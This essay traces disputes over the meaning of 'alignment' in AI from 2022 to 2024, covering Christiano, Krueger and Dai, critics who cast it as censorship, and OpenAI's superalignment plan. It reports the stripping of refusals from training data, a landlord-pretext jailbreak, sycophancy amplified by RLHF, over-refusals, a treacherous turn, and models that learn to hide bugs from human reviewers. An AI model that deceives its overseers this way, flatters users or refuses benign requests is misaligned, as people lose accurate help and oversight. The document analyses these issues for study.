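Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, agreed with Christiano that inoffensive chatbots could cause a backlash, but thought Christiano was wrong about which danger was larger. Casper said it was "overwhelmingly clear" that more hostility came from people concerned with existential risk failing to engage with present-day problems such as biased software, recommender systems and self-driving cars.

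He argued that these problems are worth working on for their own sake, as health and poverty are. Work on them also teaches lessons that carry over: a good recommender system has to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want, and a self-driving car has to notice when a situation is unlike anything in its training. He added that laws against discriminatory AI could later help regulators block more dangerous systems, partly by adding bureaucracy that slows deployment. Finally, he considered people who work on present harms natural political allies, and in recent months several of them had told him that the existential-risk community's dismissiveness made them hesitate to get involved.

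Some readers disagreed with Casper about the politics. One argued that the engineers who build advanced AI tend to see critics of bias as scolds, so people who want to influence those engineers might do better to keep their distance from those critics. Another accepted his three reasons but pointed out that some research, such as work on detecting deception by future systems, would be hard to pursue in a field devoted to current products. Casper agreed and said he had meant only that the two fields were not entirely separate.

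Casper's claim about lessons is the more persuasive part of his case, because RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games and ended up in chatbots. He supported his claim about hostility only with his own conversations. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) gives some evidence on a related question, whether attention to extreme risks distracts from present harms. He cites a study by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after two open letters had put existential risk in the news. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics. Häggström calls neither conclusive. They suggest that the two fields can grow together, but not that dismissiveness on the safety side caused the hostility. Häggström, who sympathizes with AI safety,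 also found that public calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Casper could still be right, because a survey of published statements would miss snubs in conversation.

### "Alignment-washing" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

A more hostile complaint followed in January 2023. OpenAI had published a short account of its approach to alignment, which relied first on RLHF, then on AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and finally on AI systems that do alignment research. Rob Bensinger wrote in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with this plan but strongly approved of OpenAI publishing it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans and invited readers to respond to OpenAI's.

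*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* (2023) judged the plan against a management checklist that says goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It argued that "value aligned" and "follow human intent" were neither specific nor measurable, and that the plan did not say when OpenAI would move from one stage to the next. It also objected to how OpenAI used the word "alignment". It argued that a model that fails to follow simple instructions lacks capability, and that a model that gives toxic or biased answers is not misaligned in the sense that matters. It said the goal of alignment was that AI should not kill everyone, and that "this focus should not be diluted".

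The critic also suspected OpenAI of "alignment-washing", or stretching the word "alignment" to cover things it happened to be good at, much as some companies advertise trivial environmental measures. Another commenter replied that a vague plan is just as likely to come from people still working out the details. The critic accepted that the accusation was very speculative and said much of it rested on a low private opinion of OpenAI's chief executive.

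Yudkowsky had been making a similar complaint about the word. Around this time, a deliberately clumsy replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", began to circulate. Its origin is hard to establish. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a copy of a Wiktionary entry, credits Yudkowsky with coining it in 2023 but cites no first use. Christiano called it a "recent amusing proposal" in a comment on the January critique, which is consistent with that date but doesn't confirm it. By March, in *AI 3*, an issue of his newsletter on AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz was already using "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes" as a regular heading for arguments he thought poor.

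Companies were unlikely to use the new term, "notkilleveryoneism", to advertise their chatbots. It also made the concern sound less exotic, and *Response to nostalgebraist* later defended it on the ground that wanting people not to die does not depend on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. But the term was so specific that it left out much of what its users feared. It overstated the claim of anyone who expected AI systems to seize power and permanently shut people out of every important decision, but was not confident that the systems would kill literally everyone.

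### Krueger's distinction

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised a different objection in 2023. He thought the people worried about extinction were misusing the word themselves. They used it for getting AI systems to do what we want, for getting them to *try* to do what we want, and as a new name for the community working on existential safety. He wanted to keep it for the second use, which is Christiano's intent alignment. The first use covers most AI research, and Krueger noted that ordinary engineers find it ridiculous when people act as if no one else cares whether systems work as intended. Using the word for existential safety implies that alignment is the only way to achieve it.

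He gave four reasons for keeping intent alignment and existential safety apart:

- A perfectly aligned system might be much safer than an unaligned one, but a *moderate* improvement might mainly make AI more useful and so increase demand for it.
- Even perfect intent alignment would not guarantee a good outcome. If everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, Krueger wrote, the world might end by noon, although each person's intelligence would be serving that person's own aims.
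- Laws, treaties and other forms of coordination can reduce existential risk without any technical advance.
- Some technical work that reduces the risk is not alignment either, such as methods for checking whether a system has the values its developer claims.

The first reason is the most awkward for AI companies, because training that made models like InstructGPT more useful also made them easier to sell. A modest success in alignment could leave people worse off if what matters is how long they have before someone builds a dangerous system. The second reason revives Dai's 2018 objection that an AI that faithfully helps its users may give them power faster than they learn to use it well.

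Krueger also said that people worried about extinction had first called their subject "AI safety", partly to gain mainstream acceptance. He said this worked well enough that the phrase came to cover things like self-driving cars, so they switched to "alignment" because they needed a more specific term. His later essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes his 2021 PhD thesis to that effect. One person who replied to him in 2023 expected the next terms to broaden too, with "catastrophic risk" eventually applied to accidents that kill dozens of people.

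### Four different harms

These writers worried that the word "alignment" could cause backlash, false reassurance, misdirected effort, and confusion between one technical problem and a wider aim. Someone could believe in one of these harms and not the others, but they are easy to mix up because the same word is blamed for all of them.

Christiano feared a public backlash. For that to happen, people would have to dislike a company's chatbot, learn that "alignment" made it that way, and then mistakenly withdraw support from research on dangerous systems. In December 2022 there was some evidence of the first two steps but none yet of the third.

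False reassurance, by contrast, affects people who are pleased with the product. On the day OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Jeremy Kahn (2022) told readers of his Fortune newsletter that it was unclear how close anyone was to AGI, but that companies like OpenAI were at least thinking hard about "The Alignment Problem" and "making some progress towards solving it". This was fair by Christiano's definition, but a reader who knew the problem from Bostrom's book would think of the treacherous turn, which the InstructGPT experiments did not test for. The researchers had acknowledged this in their paper, but a newsletter has less room for such qualifications.

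The argument about misdirected effort is mostly about the work rather than the word. *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* claims that the first two stages of OpenAI's plan push humanity closer to extinction, and that only the last stage, AI systems doing alignment research, could undo the damage. Even if that is true, OpenAI would have had the same commercial reasons to train models with RLHF if it had called the method "instruction training". The word does harm only if it draws money or people away from more useful work. That is plausible, since many young researchers chose their field out of worry about extinction, but neither the critic nor Krueger gave any figures. Christiano also disagreed about the work, because he thought experiments on real systems kept alignment research grounded.

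People can confuse alignment with existential safety even when companies play no part. A philanthropist who thinks the two are the same may fund only technical research and neglect regulation, and a researcher may assume that any progress on alignment must make extinction less likely. Krueger was concerned about this confusion, and safety researchers had been encouraging it since long before InstructGPT.

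### Christiano's rebuttal

Christiano shared the fear of a backlash, but in a long comment under *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* he said the critique had the history of the word wrong. He wrote that there was "no time" when alignment meant that AI doesn't kill everyone.

Christiano went through the early definitions, from Russell's "value alignment" and MIRI's "beneficial goals" to his own. He added that Bensinger and others at MIRI had proposed "alignment" to him in 2017 as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. All of these meanings cover more than keeping AI from killing everyone.

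Christiano was harshest about Yudkowsky's definition, under which alignment is whatever it takes for advanced AI to produce good outcomes. He called it "absolutely terrible". Applying it requires deciding what a good outcome is and what would bring one about, and people disagree about both. He thought researchers should define the problem they want to work on, rather than define a word as whatever really matters and then argue that their own problem is what really matters. Defining a word that way invites people to argue about what it refers to, so he had little sympathy when Yudkowsky complained that they had done so.

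Christiano concluded that the critic had treated one special case, which Christiano also cared about a great deal, as the meaning of the word. He disputed that anyone had taken a clear term from one community and corrupted it, saying that the community itself had been "bad at defining and using terms", had slid between meanings, and had hidden disputed factual claims in its definitions. He suggested "AI safety" for reducing harm from AI in general and "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. He was sympathetic to "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for preventing AI from deliberately killing everyone, though he usually used a longer phrase to describe that goal.

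The critic conceded that Bostrom's definition might be broad, but argued that the chapter around it was plainly about existential danger, not things like gender bias. On reflection, though, the critic no longer believed that "alignment" had ever referred only to existential risk, just that people on LessWrong had *usually* used it that way. The critic then openly moved to a smaller claim, that *some* of what OpenAI called alignment, such as getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better, was really capability.

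Christiano split this example in two. He counted teaching a model to understand instructions as improving its capability, and training it to follow instructions it already understands as alignment. He acknowledged that some people would call both alignment, depending on how they read "trying to do what H wants". The assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is trying to do *whatever* the operator wants, but not the particular thing the operator wants. If alignment means trying to do that particular thing, teaching the assistant about the operator's taste would make it more aligned.

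InstructGPT's training involved both alignment and capability, as Christiano distinguished them. GPT-3 did better with a good prompt, which suggests that it already understood many instructions, so training it to follow them by default counts as alignment. But the contractors also preferred responses that showed better understanding, so the training rewarded capability too. The critic was therefore right that the label covered some capability, but wrong that instruction-following was only capability.

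Christiano also answered the point about Bostrom, arguing that if the control problem concerns only superintelligence, then either nobody can research it with today's systems or some current work counts because it is relevant to superintelligence. In the second case, people would still have to argue about which work is relevant, and no definition can settle that. Christiano wrote that the critic could use "alignment" however they liked, but that this was "a lame thing to get angry at labs about", and that anyone who used the word that way should expect the confusion to continue.

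### Dai and Christiano on the original breadth

Christiano then had to defend his history against Wei Dai, who argued in a reply to Krueger's note that "AI alignment" had started out with a broader, less precise meaning than Christiano claimed. Dai said Christiano had caused much of the confusion, probably by accident, by giving the term a narrower meaning in 2018. After an earlier argument between them, Christiano had begun to say "intent alignment" instead. Dai wanted to return to the broad meaning and to say "AI x-safety" (short for existential safety) where that would be misunderstood. He pointed out that the AI Alignment Forum had taken its name from the broad meaning, so it would be odd to narrow the word now.

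The main evidence was Yudkowsky's article for Arbital. Christiano at first thought it was written after his own usage, because the page had no date and the Internet Archive first captured it in late 2017. But Dai had a screenshot of a January 2017 edit that already contained the broad definition, and the article itself dated from 2015. Christiano conceded that this was evidence of an earlier, very broad usage. Dai also quoted a 2017 document in which Christiano had defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests".

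Christiano's better argument was that almost every problem people discussed under the name was also a problem of intent alignment. Dai had mentioned a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, but there the phrase first comes up in connection with a robot whose utility function does not match ours, and the problems that follow all concern giving agents the right goals. Making an AI better at politics, so that it doesn't start a war by accident, fits the broad definition, but Christiano thought that very few people at the time would have called it value alignment. The same definition would include all of AI ethics, and even work on making AI more capable, if that work led to better outcomes. He was willing to say that some people had used the term more broadly, but not that it had clearly had a broader meaning.

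Dai showed that the broad definition was early and that its author meant it to cover the whole field, and Christiano showed that the examples were narrower than the definition. Neither found an early text that used "alignment" to mean only preventing extinction. Krueger, whose note had started the argument, thought the history mattered much less than agreeing on good terms for the future.

### Does the drift claim survive?

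None of the early definitions of alignment equated it with stopping AI from killing everyone, and Russell's covered even household robots. The strongest version of the complaint, that the word once had this meaning and companies took it over, is false. The critic who made the accusation withdrew this part of it within a few replies.

A more careful version of the complaint is that the word applied only to machines smarter than people. MIRI in 2014, Bostrom and, in effect, Yudkowsky used it that way, but Russell and Christiano did not. People who learned the word from MIRI could fairly say that OpenAI had dropped a condition from their definition, but Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, and the OpenAI researchers who wrote about Codex, were drawing on Christiano's definition, which never had it. Yudkowsky's definition also does little to support the complaint once the condition is relaxed,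 because a chatbot that refuses to help with a bank robbery is arguably a good outcome.

No one ever had exclusive use of the word. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025) points out that sociologists were already using "alignment" in much the sense AI researchers now give it. Yudkowsky's 2016 talk does not cite them, and the post guesses that he considered the word part of ordinary intellectual vocabulary.

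It is still fair to say that the typical use of "alignment" changed. Before 2021, someone who wrote "AI alignment" was usually thinking of very capable future machines, and often of extinction, even if their definition was broader. By the end of 2022, the same words often referred to a procedure for making a chatbot helpful and polite. Krueger's 2021 thesis is useful evidence of the earlier usage because it predates the complaints and describes "alignment" as *more* specific to existential risk than "safety". Bai and colleagues' "alignment training" shows the later usage. These are only examples. A proper test would record what kind of system the word referred to in a random sample of papers from each year, and nobody in these arguments had done that.

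A survey of current opinion cannot replace such a count. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* reports informal Twitter polls in which respondents split about evenly over whether alignment means only being able to point an AI at a chosen goal ("aimability") or also includes choosing the right goal ("goalcraft"). The polls still support Christiano's account of a community that had never agreed on its terms. The split is close to the one between him and Dai, and it would have existed even if no company had trained a chatbot.

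Christiano thought the companies were using "alignment" correctly, but also that the public might come to hate it because of them. These views are consistent, because the change in typical use can do harm even though nobody misused the word.

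## Criticism of alignment as politeness, censorship and brand protection, 2023 to 2024

Christiano had worried that people annoyed by cautious chatbots would turn against alignment as a whole. During 2023, many people came across the word without having read his definition or MIRI's. Some programmers and investors knew it as the reason a chatbot refused their requests or lectured them, and some academic critics saw it as a flattering name for product development.

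### Removing the refusals

By spring 2023, hobbyists were building their own chatbots from LLaMA, a language model from Meta. To train it, they needed thousands of instructions with good answers, and the easy way to get them was to ask ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's answers were refusals, so the new chatbots learned to refuse as well.

In *Uncensored Models* (May 2023), the programmer Eric Hartford explained how he undid this. He gave an example from the training data of a chatbot called WizardLM. The instruction is to imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five quotes about success. The recorded answer is that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, including espionage. A useful answer would have pointed out that a 13-letter message doesn't fit in the last letters of five quotes.

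Hartford adapted a script that other people had written for a different chatbot and used it to remove refusals and answers he considered biased from WizardLM's roughly 70,000 examples. He then trained LLaMA on the rest, following WizardLM's original procedure as closely as he could. The training took about a day on four rented processors. ChatGPT declined to write a string of obscene insults, and Hartford reported that his model was much more compliant. A reader asked how he could recognise a biased answer, and whether he was just adding his own bias. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but Hartford offered no test for bias.

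The download page for one of these models, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, describes the deleted answers as containing "alignment / moralizing". Hartford wanted a model without any built-in alignment so that people could add whatever kind they liked. He didn't object to alignment in a public chatbot, and thought OpenAI's version was pretty good for general purposes. He also noted that it gave the company "political, legal, and PR protection". But he thought that novelists need villains who do terrible things, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have their own model. Above all, he thought that software on his own computer should do what he wanted, as his toaster did.

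That last demand is very close to Christiano's intent alignment, with the computer's owner as the operator. Hartford's filtered model still learned to follow instructions, which was most of what OpenAI had meant when it called InstructGPT "more aligned", but Hartford used "alignment" for the rest of assistant training. By the Codex paper's standard, a model that could help the imaginary spy but refused would be *misaligned*.

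### Andreessen and the "thought police"

On 6 June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. Guzman described it as a nearly 7,000-word manifesto against "freaking out" about AI (*Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, 2023).

In Andreessen's short history of the vocabulary, people who feared that AI would kill everyone first used the term "AI safety". The term then changed to "AI alignment", which was used by people worried about hate speech and misinformation. The first group, frustrated, now wanted to say "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Andreessen thought was at least clear. He was right that the group was frustrated and that "safety" came before "alignment", but he had the reason for the change backwards. As Krueger had written in 2021, the people worried about extinction adopted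 "alignment" themselves because "safety" had become too broad. Andreessen's description fits how many people used "alignment" after ChatGPT, but not how the word entered the field.

He objected mainly to the phrase "human values", because somebody has to decide which humans' values count. He compared alignment to the "trust and safety" departments that remove posts from social media. He accepted that every platform needs some restrictions, for instance on child pornography and incitement to violence. But he believed that once a company has a system for restricting the worst content, governments and activists will always demand that it restrict more. He expected AI to become the "control layer" for everything, so he thought the fight over its rules would matter far more than the fight over social media. He told readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI".

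The essay gives no example of a government or pressure group making such demands of an AI company, so its argument depends on how similar chatbots are to social media. Mona Wang and Göksel later supplied some examples in *AI Alignment Is Censorship* (2025), from a very different political position. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI gave ChatGPT hidden instructions to refuse general questions about voting procedures, such as how to register. DeepSeek's Chinese models would not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Wang and Göksel feared that the Trump administration would put similar pressure on American companies over abortion and gender.

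They also gave a legal reason to expect chatbots to be more restricted than social media. Section 230, an American law, makes it hard to hold a platform liable for what its users post. But AI companies argue in copyright disputes that their models produce content rather than host it, which could make the companies liable for what the models write. Wang and Göksel observed that people could share lock-picking guides on Instagram while ChatGPT refused to provide one.

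They went further and wrote that *all* alignment is censorship, which they defined as any intentional suppression of content by a state or corporation. They did not think censorship was always wrong. Their claim about alignment is too broad even by their own definition. When InstructGPT followed a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, instead of listing more questions, OpenAI had not suppressed anything the user wanted to read.

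### Was this the backlash Christiano predicted?

Critics of chatbot alignment differed in their views on existential risk. Hartford disliked how chatbots behaved and knew that people called the cause "alignment", but he did not object to research on dangerous future systems. Andreessen rejected the fear of extinction and compared the people who held it to an apocalypse cult. However, he carefully separated that fear from the "alignment" he disliked, so his contempt for it did not come from confusing the two. Wang and Göksel called the debate about existential risk a distraction from the power that AI companies already had.

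Better evidence for Christiano's prediction comes from people who tried to win over conservatives. In the discussion of *Making a conservative case for alignment*, advocates who had spoken with lawmakers contrasted their proposals with attempts to "just make AI woke", presumably because they expected some listeners to confuse the two. They also reported that conservatives began suggesting solutions once they understood the concern, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute. Advocates have an interest in reporting success, but if their account is roughly right, a conversation could clear up the confusion Christiano feared.

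### Alignment as product development

Jessica Dai had a different complaint. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in 2023, she argued that alignment work was often "product development in disguise". OpenAI and Anthropic might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but they also had to sell chatbots, which she called their "financial sidequest". She said RLHF did much the same thing as the focus groups companies had long used to find out which products people preferred. In her view, values that make a chatbot useful are much easier to specify than values that might prevent a disaster. "Helpful, honest and harmless" was a reasonable standard for a product, and Anthropic used it in its marketing.

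She also thought that this training taught a chatbot to *sound* good. Under some of the written principles that Anthropic used to train its chatbot, Claude, the better answer was the one that "indicates" or "implies" that the AI had good aims, and an answer can imply that whether or not it is true. She tested ChatGPT and Claude by asking each to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT invented Mei Ling and Claude invented Mei Chen, both of them shy, diligent and resentful of their parents' high expectations. This is only one answer from each model, but neither contains a slur or anything else a simple check for offensive language would catch.

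Bostrom's treacherous turn also depends on her distinction between sounding good and being good. She said that many people worried about extinction had similar doubts about the companies, but she disagreed with them about where the danger came from. An AI can cause a catastrophe only if people give it power over things like electricity grids and policy, and she thought excited talk about superintelligence encouraged people to do that.

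She found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research were so good for business. The history of RLHF weakens this suspicion, because Christiano and Leike developed it years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, and Christiano saw it as a step towards supervising much more capable systems. Commercial incentives better explain why the part of the plan that improved products later became standard practice across the industry.

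Critics disagreed about which way companies' incentives pushed. Hartford, Wang and Göksel thought that companies restricted their models too much in order to avoid scandals and lawsuits. Jessica Dai thought that companies wanted to restrict them as little as possible, since a general-purpose product has to suit many customers, and she cited OpenAI's plan to give ChatGPT minimal rules that users could customise. Both pressures are real, so a company would gain from refusing requests that could end up in a newspaper while allowing nearly everything else. Neither the refusals nor the permissiveness has much to do with preventing extinction.

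### An "empty signifier"

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, doubted that "alignment" had a settled meaning for anyone to distort. They borrowed the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word that has no fixed meaning but that many groups can rally around. "Freedom" might be an example, since opponents in the same election can both campaign for it. Laclau thought such words help powerful groups stay in power, because these groups can define the words to suit their own aims and present those aims as what everybody wants.

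Kirk and colleagues found some papers about aligning AI with people's wants, motives, intentions, expectations or standards, and others about preventing suffering or extinction. Few people would object to any of these goals in the abstract. But a company that trains a model has to write instructions for the people who rate its answers, and whoever writes those instructions decides what "alignment" means.

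Their remedy was for researchers to state openly how they had made two decisions. One is whether to ask raters about quality in general or about named traits such as honesty. The other is whether to define those terms for the raters or let them use their own judgement. This gives four combinations, with an example of each from their review:

| | The researchers define the terms | The raters use their own judgement |
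|---|---|---|
| **General quality** | OpenAI asked which summary was best, and explained in detail what makes a summary good | A public website asked visitors which of two chatbots gave the better answer |
| **Named traits** | Google asked whether answers were safe, and based its definition on its own AI principles | Bai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and harmlessness, and left both words mostly to crowdworkers |

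Kirk and colleagues did not recommend one combination over the others. Some traits, such as the length of an answer, hardly need defining, but harmlessness does. They illustrated the first kind by quoting a 1745 Polish dictionary, whose entry for "horse" said that everyone can see what a horse is.

The choice affects how to interpret disagreement among raters. If OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's contractors to apply a single standard, their disagreements were mostly errors, which clearer instructions would reduce. If it wanted to know what different people prefer, the disagreements were part of what it was trying to learn. Letting raters decide can also hide who has power, because a small group of American crowdworkers may end up setting the rules for users everywhere.

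The diagnosis fits phrases like "aligned with human values" better than it fits the word's whole history. Christiano's definition specifies whose wishes count, even if nobody knows how to tell what a machine is "trying" to do. Laclau's separate term "floating signifier", for a word whose meaning shifts with its context, seems closer to how "alignment" passed from MIRI to OpenAI to Hartford. Kirk and colleagues' remedy would still have prevented some of the confusion, though it only describes what a developer asked for, not whether the trained model has adopted those aims or only learned to produce answers that raters like.

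### When helpful, honest and harmless conflict

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined Anthropic's goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They accepted that training on human feedback had improved language models, but called it "woefully insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical.

Some of their objections concern harmlessness. In later work, Anthropic replaced many of its human raters with a language model, which it instructed, among other things, to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues replied that these virtues can conflict and that having them does not guarantee a harmless answer. Speaking up, for example, can be ethical but impolite. They also warned that too much caution makes a model useless. It might refuse to tell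 a story about a trans person, or to explain how to "kill a Linux process", the usual term for stopping a program.

Other objections concern honesty. A chatbot that says "I'm sorry" is pleasant to use, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues were confident that it did not have the feelings the phrase suggests. They also cited Sharma and colleagues' finding that people and reward models sometimes rate an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one.

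Suppose a retired engineer has spent eight years on a method for squaring the circle with a ruler and compass, and asks a chatbot whether it works. It can't, because a mathematician proved in 1882 that this is impossible. The honest answer will offend him. The chatbot could avoid offending him by praising his originality and suggesting that he send the work to a journal. He would probably find that reply helpful that evening, but not after the journal had rejected his work.

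RLHF settles such conflicts by asking raters, and it can turn a slight preference into a firm rule. Say 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, and the reward model learns this split exactly. Under the penalised reward described earlier, with β at 0.1, the best possible model multiplies the odds of flattery over honesty by

(0.60 / 0.40)^(1/β) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

If the model was equally likely to give either answer before this training, it would now flatter the engineer about 98% of the time. Real training pushes the model in the same direction, but usually not as far. Jessica Dai had described the method as taking a fuzzy average of what people want. In this example the result is worse than an average, because the 40% who preferred honesty have almost no influence on it.

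A tactful chatbot could do better than either answer by telling the engineer about the 1882 proof and offering to help him find his mistake. Many apparent conflicts between honesty and kindness can be resolved this way, but he may be offended however gently the chatbot tells him, and then somebody has to decide which aim comes first. Doctors face the same problem, and nobody concludes that medicine should give up either aim. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argued more persuasively that such conflicts are unavoidable because language models are meant to be general-purpose, with no clear boundaries to their safe use. They concluded that no purely technical method could align AI with human values, and they wanted laws, public deliberation and smaller models built for limited purposes.

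### Whose rules?

The safety researchers on LessWrong and these critics agreed that companies had stretched the word, but they wanted opposite remedies. The critic of OpenAI's alignment plan wanted "alignment" to stay focused on preventing extinction. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues thought the usual approach was already too narrow because it left out institutions and politics. Wang and Göksel preferred to call the whole practice censorship. Jessica Dai came closest to the safety researchers. She also complained that work on making chatbots pleasant was passing for work on preventing catastrophe, but she did not share their view of how a catastrophe would happen. Meanwhile, the companies' usage was spreading. In the discussion of *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, one participant observed that the major AI companies seemed to call a model "aligned" if it did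 what users wanted, respected moral norms and avoided harmful content.

One reply to much of the criticism is that a chatbot is aligned when it does what its developer wants, even if what the developer wants is silly. A chatbot that is told not to swear, and doesn't swear however hard a user tries to make it, meets that definition. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano used offensive answers as an example because models often gave them when the company "would prefer otherwise". He thought people should judge the method separately from a company's decisions about how to use it. He also thought it better for customers, developers and regulators to choose how an AI behaves than to leave this to accidents of training.

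The reply works well against critics who say that a refusal is not really alignment. ChatGPT was aligned with OpenAI when it declined to explain how to register to vote, even though the refusal was useless to the voter. Hartford and OpenAI disagreed about which of them should be the operator. But the reply does not cover every annoying refusal. No developer wants its chatbot to mistake a question about killing a Linux process for a murder plot, so a model that does this fails both the developer and the user.

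A company that cannot stop its chatbot from swearing probably could not stop a much more capable system from doing worse. Success with swearing is much weaker evidence that the company could control a dangerous system, because a system planning a treacherous turn would also obey a rule against swearing. Rules about rudeness also vary by decade and company, whereas almost everyone agrees on what would count as killing everybody.

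The reply also does not answer Andreessen's question about whose values a model should follow. A reliable way to make a model obey its developer is just as useful to a developer who takes orders from a censor. Ball and Hackemann (2026) made this argument to machine learning researchers in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, and called alignment methods "dual-use technologies" that some people were already using for censorship and manipulation. Their worry is hard to reconcile with Jessica Dai's, because a method that changes only how a chatbot sounds would make a poor tool for a censor. Alignment methods were also still unreliable in early 2025. Wang and Göksel reported that a user who wanted to know how to break into a house could get around the refusal by claiming to be the landlord.

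## OpenAI's "superalignment" announcement, July 2023

By the summer of 2023, people used "alignment" for the training that made ChatGPT polite, for the prevention of human extinction, and for several things in between. On 5 July OpenAI added the term "superalignment". In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, announced a team that would work only on aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

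### What OpenAI promised

Leike and Sutskever asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The goal of following human intent is close to Christiano's intent alignment. The condition that the systems be much smarter than humans resembles the one in MIRI's 2014 definition. OpenAI had left that condition out when it called InstructGPT "more aligned". Leike and Sutskever thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. They wrote that OpenAI had no way to control such a system or stop it from "going rogue".

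A footnote explains that Leike and Sutskever chose superintelligence rather than AGI as their target to stress a much higher level of ability. AGI refers to breadth of ability, as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained in its newsletter. Leike and Sutskever were very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they aimed for the harder problem.

They did not say whose intent the systems should follow. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview for Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Leike said that the team wanted to work out how to align one AI system with one set of human values. He considered it important to decide which values to use and how to gather them fairly from society, but left those questions to other people. Answering Andreessen's complaint that somebody has to choose the values was therefore not part of the team's job.

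The team gave itself four years to solve the "core technical challenges", which was a deadline rather than a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast about two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Rob Wiblin that nobody knew how much time there was, and that the deadline was ambitious but he thought the team could meet it.

In another footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities that it has been solved. OpenAI could not meet this standard just by announcing success, and Leike said he wanted outside auditors because it is easy to convince yourself that you have done a good job. But OpenAI did not specify there how many researchers would have to agree, and a whole field can be wrong. If the team was not highly confident in its solution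 after four years, OpenAI hoped only that the team's findings would help everyone "plan appropriately".

OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power, or "compute", it had "secured to date" to alignment over the next four years. Leike explained that this covered the chips OpenAI could already use and those it had ordered. He thought it was probably more than everyone in the world had spent on alignment research until then. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and bought another 900 by 2027, alignment would get 20 units under OpenAI's wording and 200 if future purchases counted.

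The pledge was ambiguous even when read correctly. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, since another group might run the team's methods on a large scale. The announcement also gave no yearly schedule. A source later told Fortune (2024) that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. Fortune also reported that the team never received anything close to 20%.

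The team would not work on making ChatGPT safer or on dealing with misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption or people's overreliance on AI. Leike and Sutskever wrote that its work was in addition to OpenAI's efforts on these problems. One of Wiblin's listeners asked why OpenAI didn't first fix GPT-4's jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Leike wanted that work to continue, but said getting very good at it wouldn't help much with the hard problems of aligning superintelligence.

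### The argument that RLHF will not scale

The announcement was unusually blunt about the limits of RLHF, the method that had made OpenAI's products successful. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it works only if people can tell which answers are better. Leike thought they mostly could with ChatGPT, because its tasks were not very complex. He expected this to change as models took on harder work, because people's ability to judge answers does not improve as models do.

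Some illustrative numbers show what would happen. Suppose a labeller compares two answers, one of which really is better, and picks the better one with probability *p*. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the labeller's choice provides this much information about which it is, in bits:

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A labeller who never makes a mistake provides one bit of information per comparison. One who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits, so OpenAI would need more comparisons but would still learn what it wanted to know. One who is right 50% of the time is guessing and provides no information.

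A labeller who is right only 40% of the time is worse than useless. In principle, someone who knew about the problem could reverse all the labeller's choices and learn a little from them, but finding out would take a better judge. Hiring more people does not help either if they all tend to make the same mistake:

| How often each labeller is right | Information per comparison | How often a majority of three labellers is right | Which answer training favours |
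|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 97% | The better one |
| 50% | None | 50% | Neither |
| 40% | 0.03 bits, but only if someone reverses the choices | 35% | The worse one |

RLHF can then exaggerate the error, as in the example of the retired engineer and the flattering chatbot. If 60% of labellers prefer the worse answer, a model that started out equally likely to give either could end up giving the worse one about 98% of the time.

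A labeller who couldn't tell good answers from bad would still be right half the time. To do worse than chance, people have to find bad answers more convincing than good ones, and training a model can cause this. Leike's example was code, in which people are bad at finding bugs. OpenAI wants a model to learn not to write bugs, but a model that learns to avoid only the bugs people find will get the same scores. If such a model ever had a reason to hide a security hole in its code, it would already have learned from training which kinds of bugs people miss.

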